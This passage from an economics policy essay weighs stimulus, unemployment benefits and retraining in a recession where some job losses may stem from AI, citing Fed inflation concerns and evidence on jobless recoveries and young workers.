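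The worked example gives some reason to begin with stimulus. The country loses 4.2 million jobs, of which 2.4 million are exposed to AI. Even with a ratio of 0.8, AI accounts for at most about a third of the losses, and with a ratio of 1.5, 14%. Most of the other lost jobs should be easier to restore by raising demand. But some would not return, because normal recessions also destroy jobs permanently, as happened with routine jobs in the United States after 1990.

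Inflation could limit stimulus. *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Cook saw AI adding to inflation in September, partly because data centres compete with the rest of the economy for construction, labour and energy. A task force is due to advise the Fed on AI's implications for policy by the end of the year.

Unemployment benefits are useful whatever caused the job loss, since a dismissed clerk needs an income whether or not the job will return. Retraining is a harder choice. Workers give up less to retrain in a recession, but Barr calls the record of efforts to help displaced workers "not encouraging". A government could prepare courses early and expand them if sales recover and jobs exposed to AI do not. Jaimovich and Siu's counterfactual suggests that employment should otherwise begin to rise within about seven months of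 a recession's end. A longer delay would be a reason to shift money towards retraining, though it would not prove that AI was responsible.

Waiting for stronger proof would especially harm young people, because starting work in a weak job market can reduce their earnings for years. If the next recovery resembles the last few jobless recoveries, a graduate who is 22 when the recession begins will be 24 or 25 when employment starts to rise.
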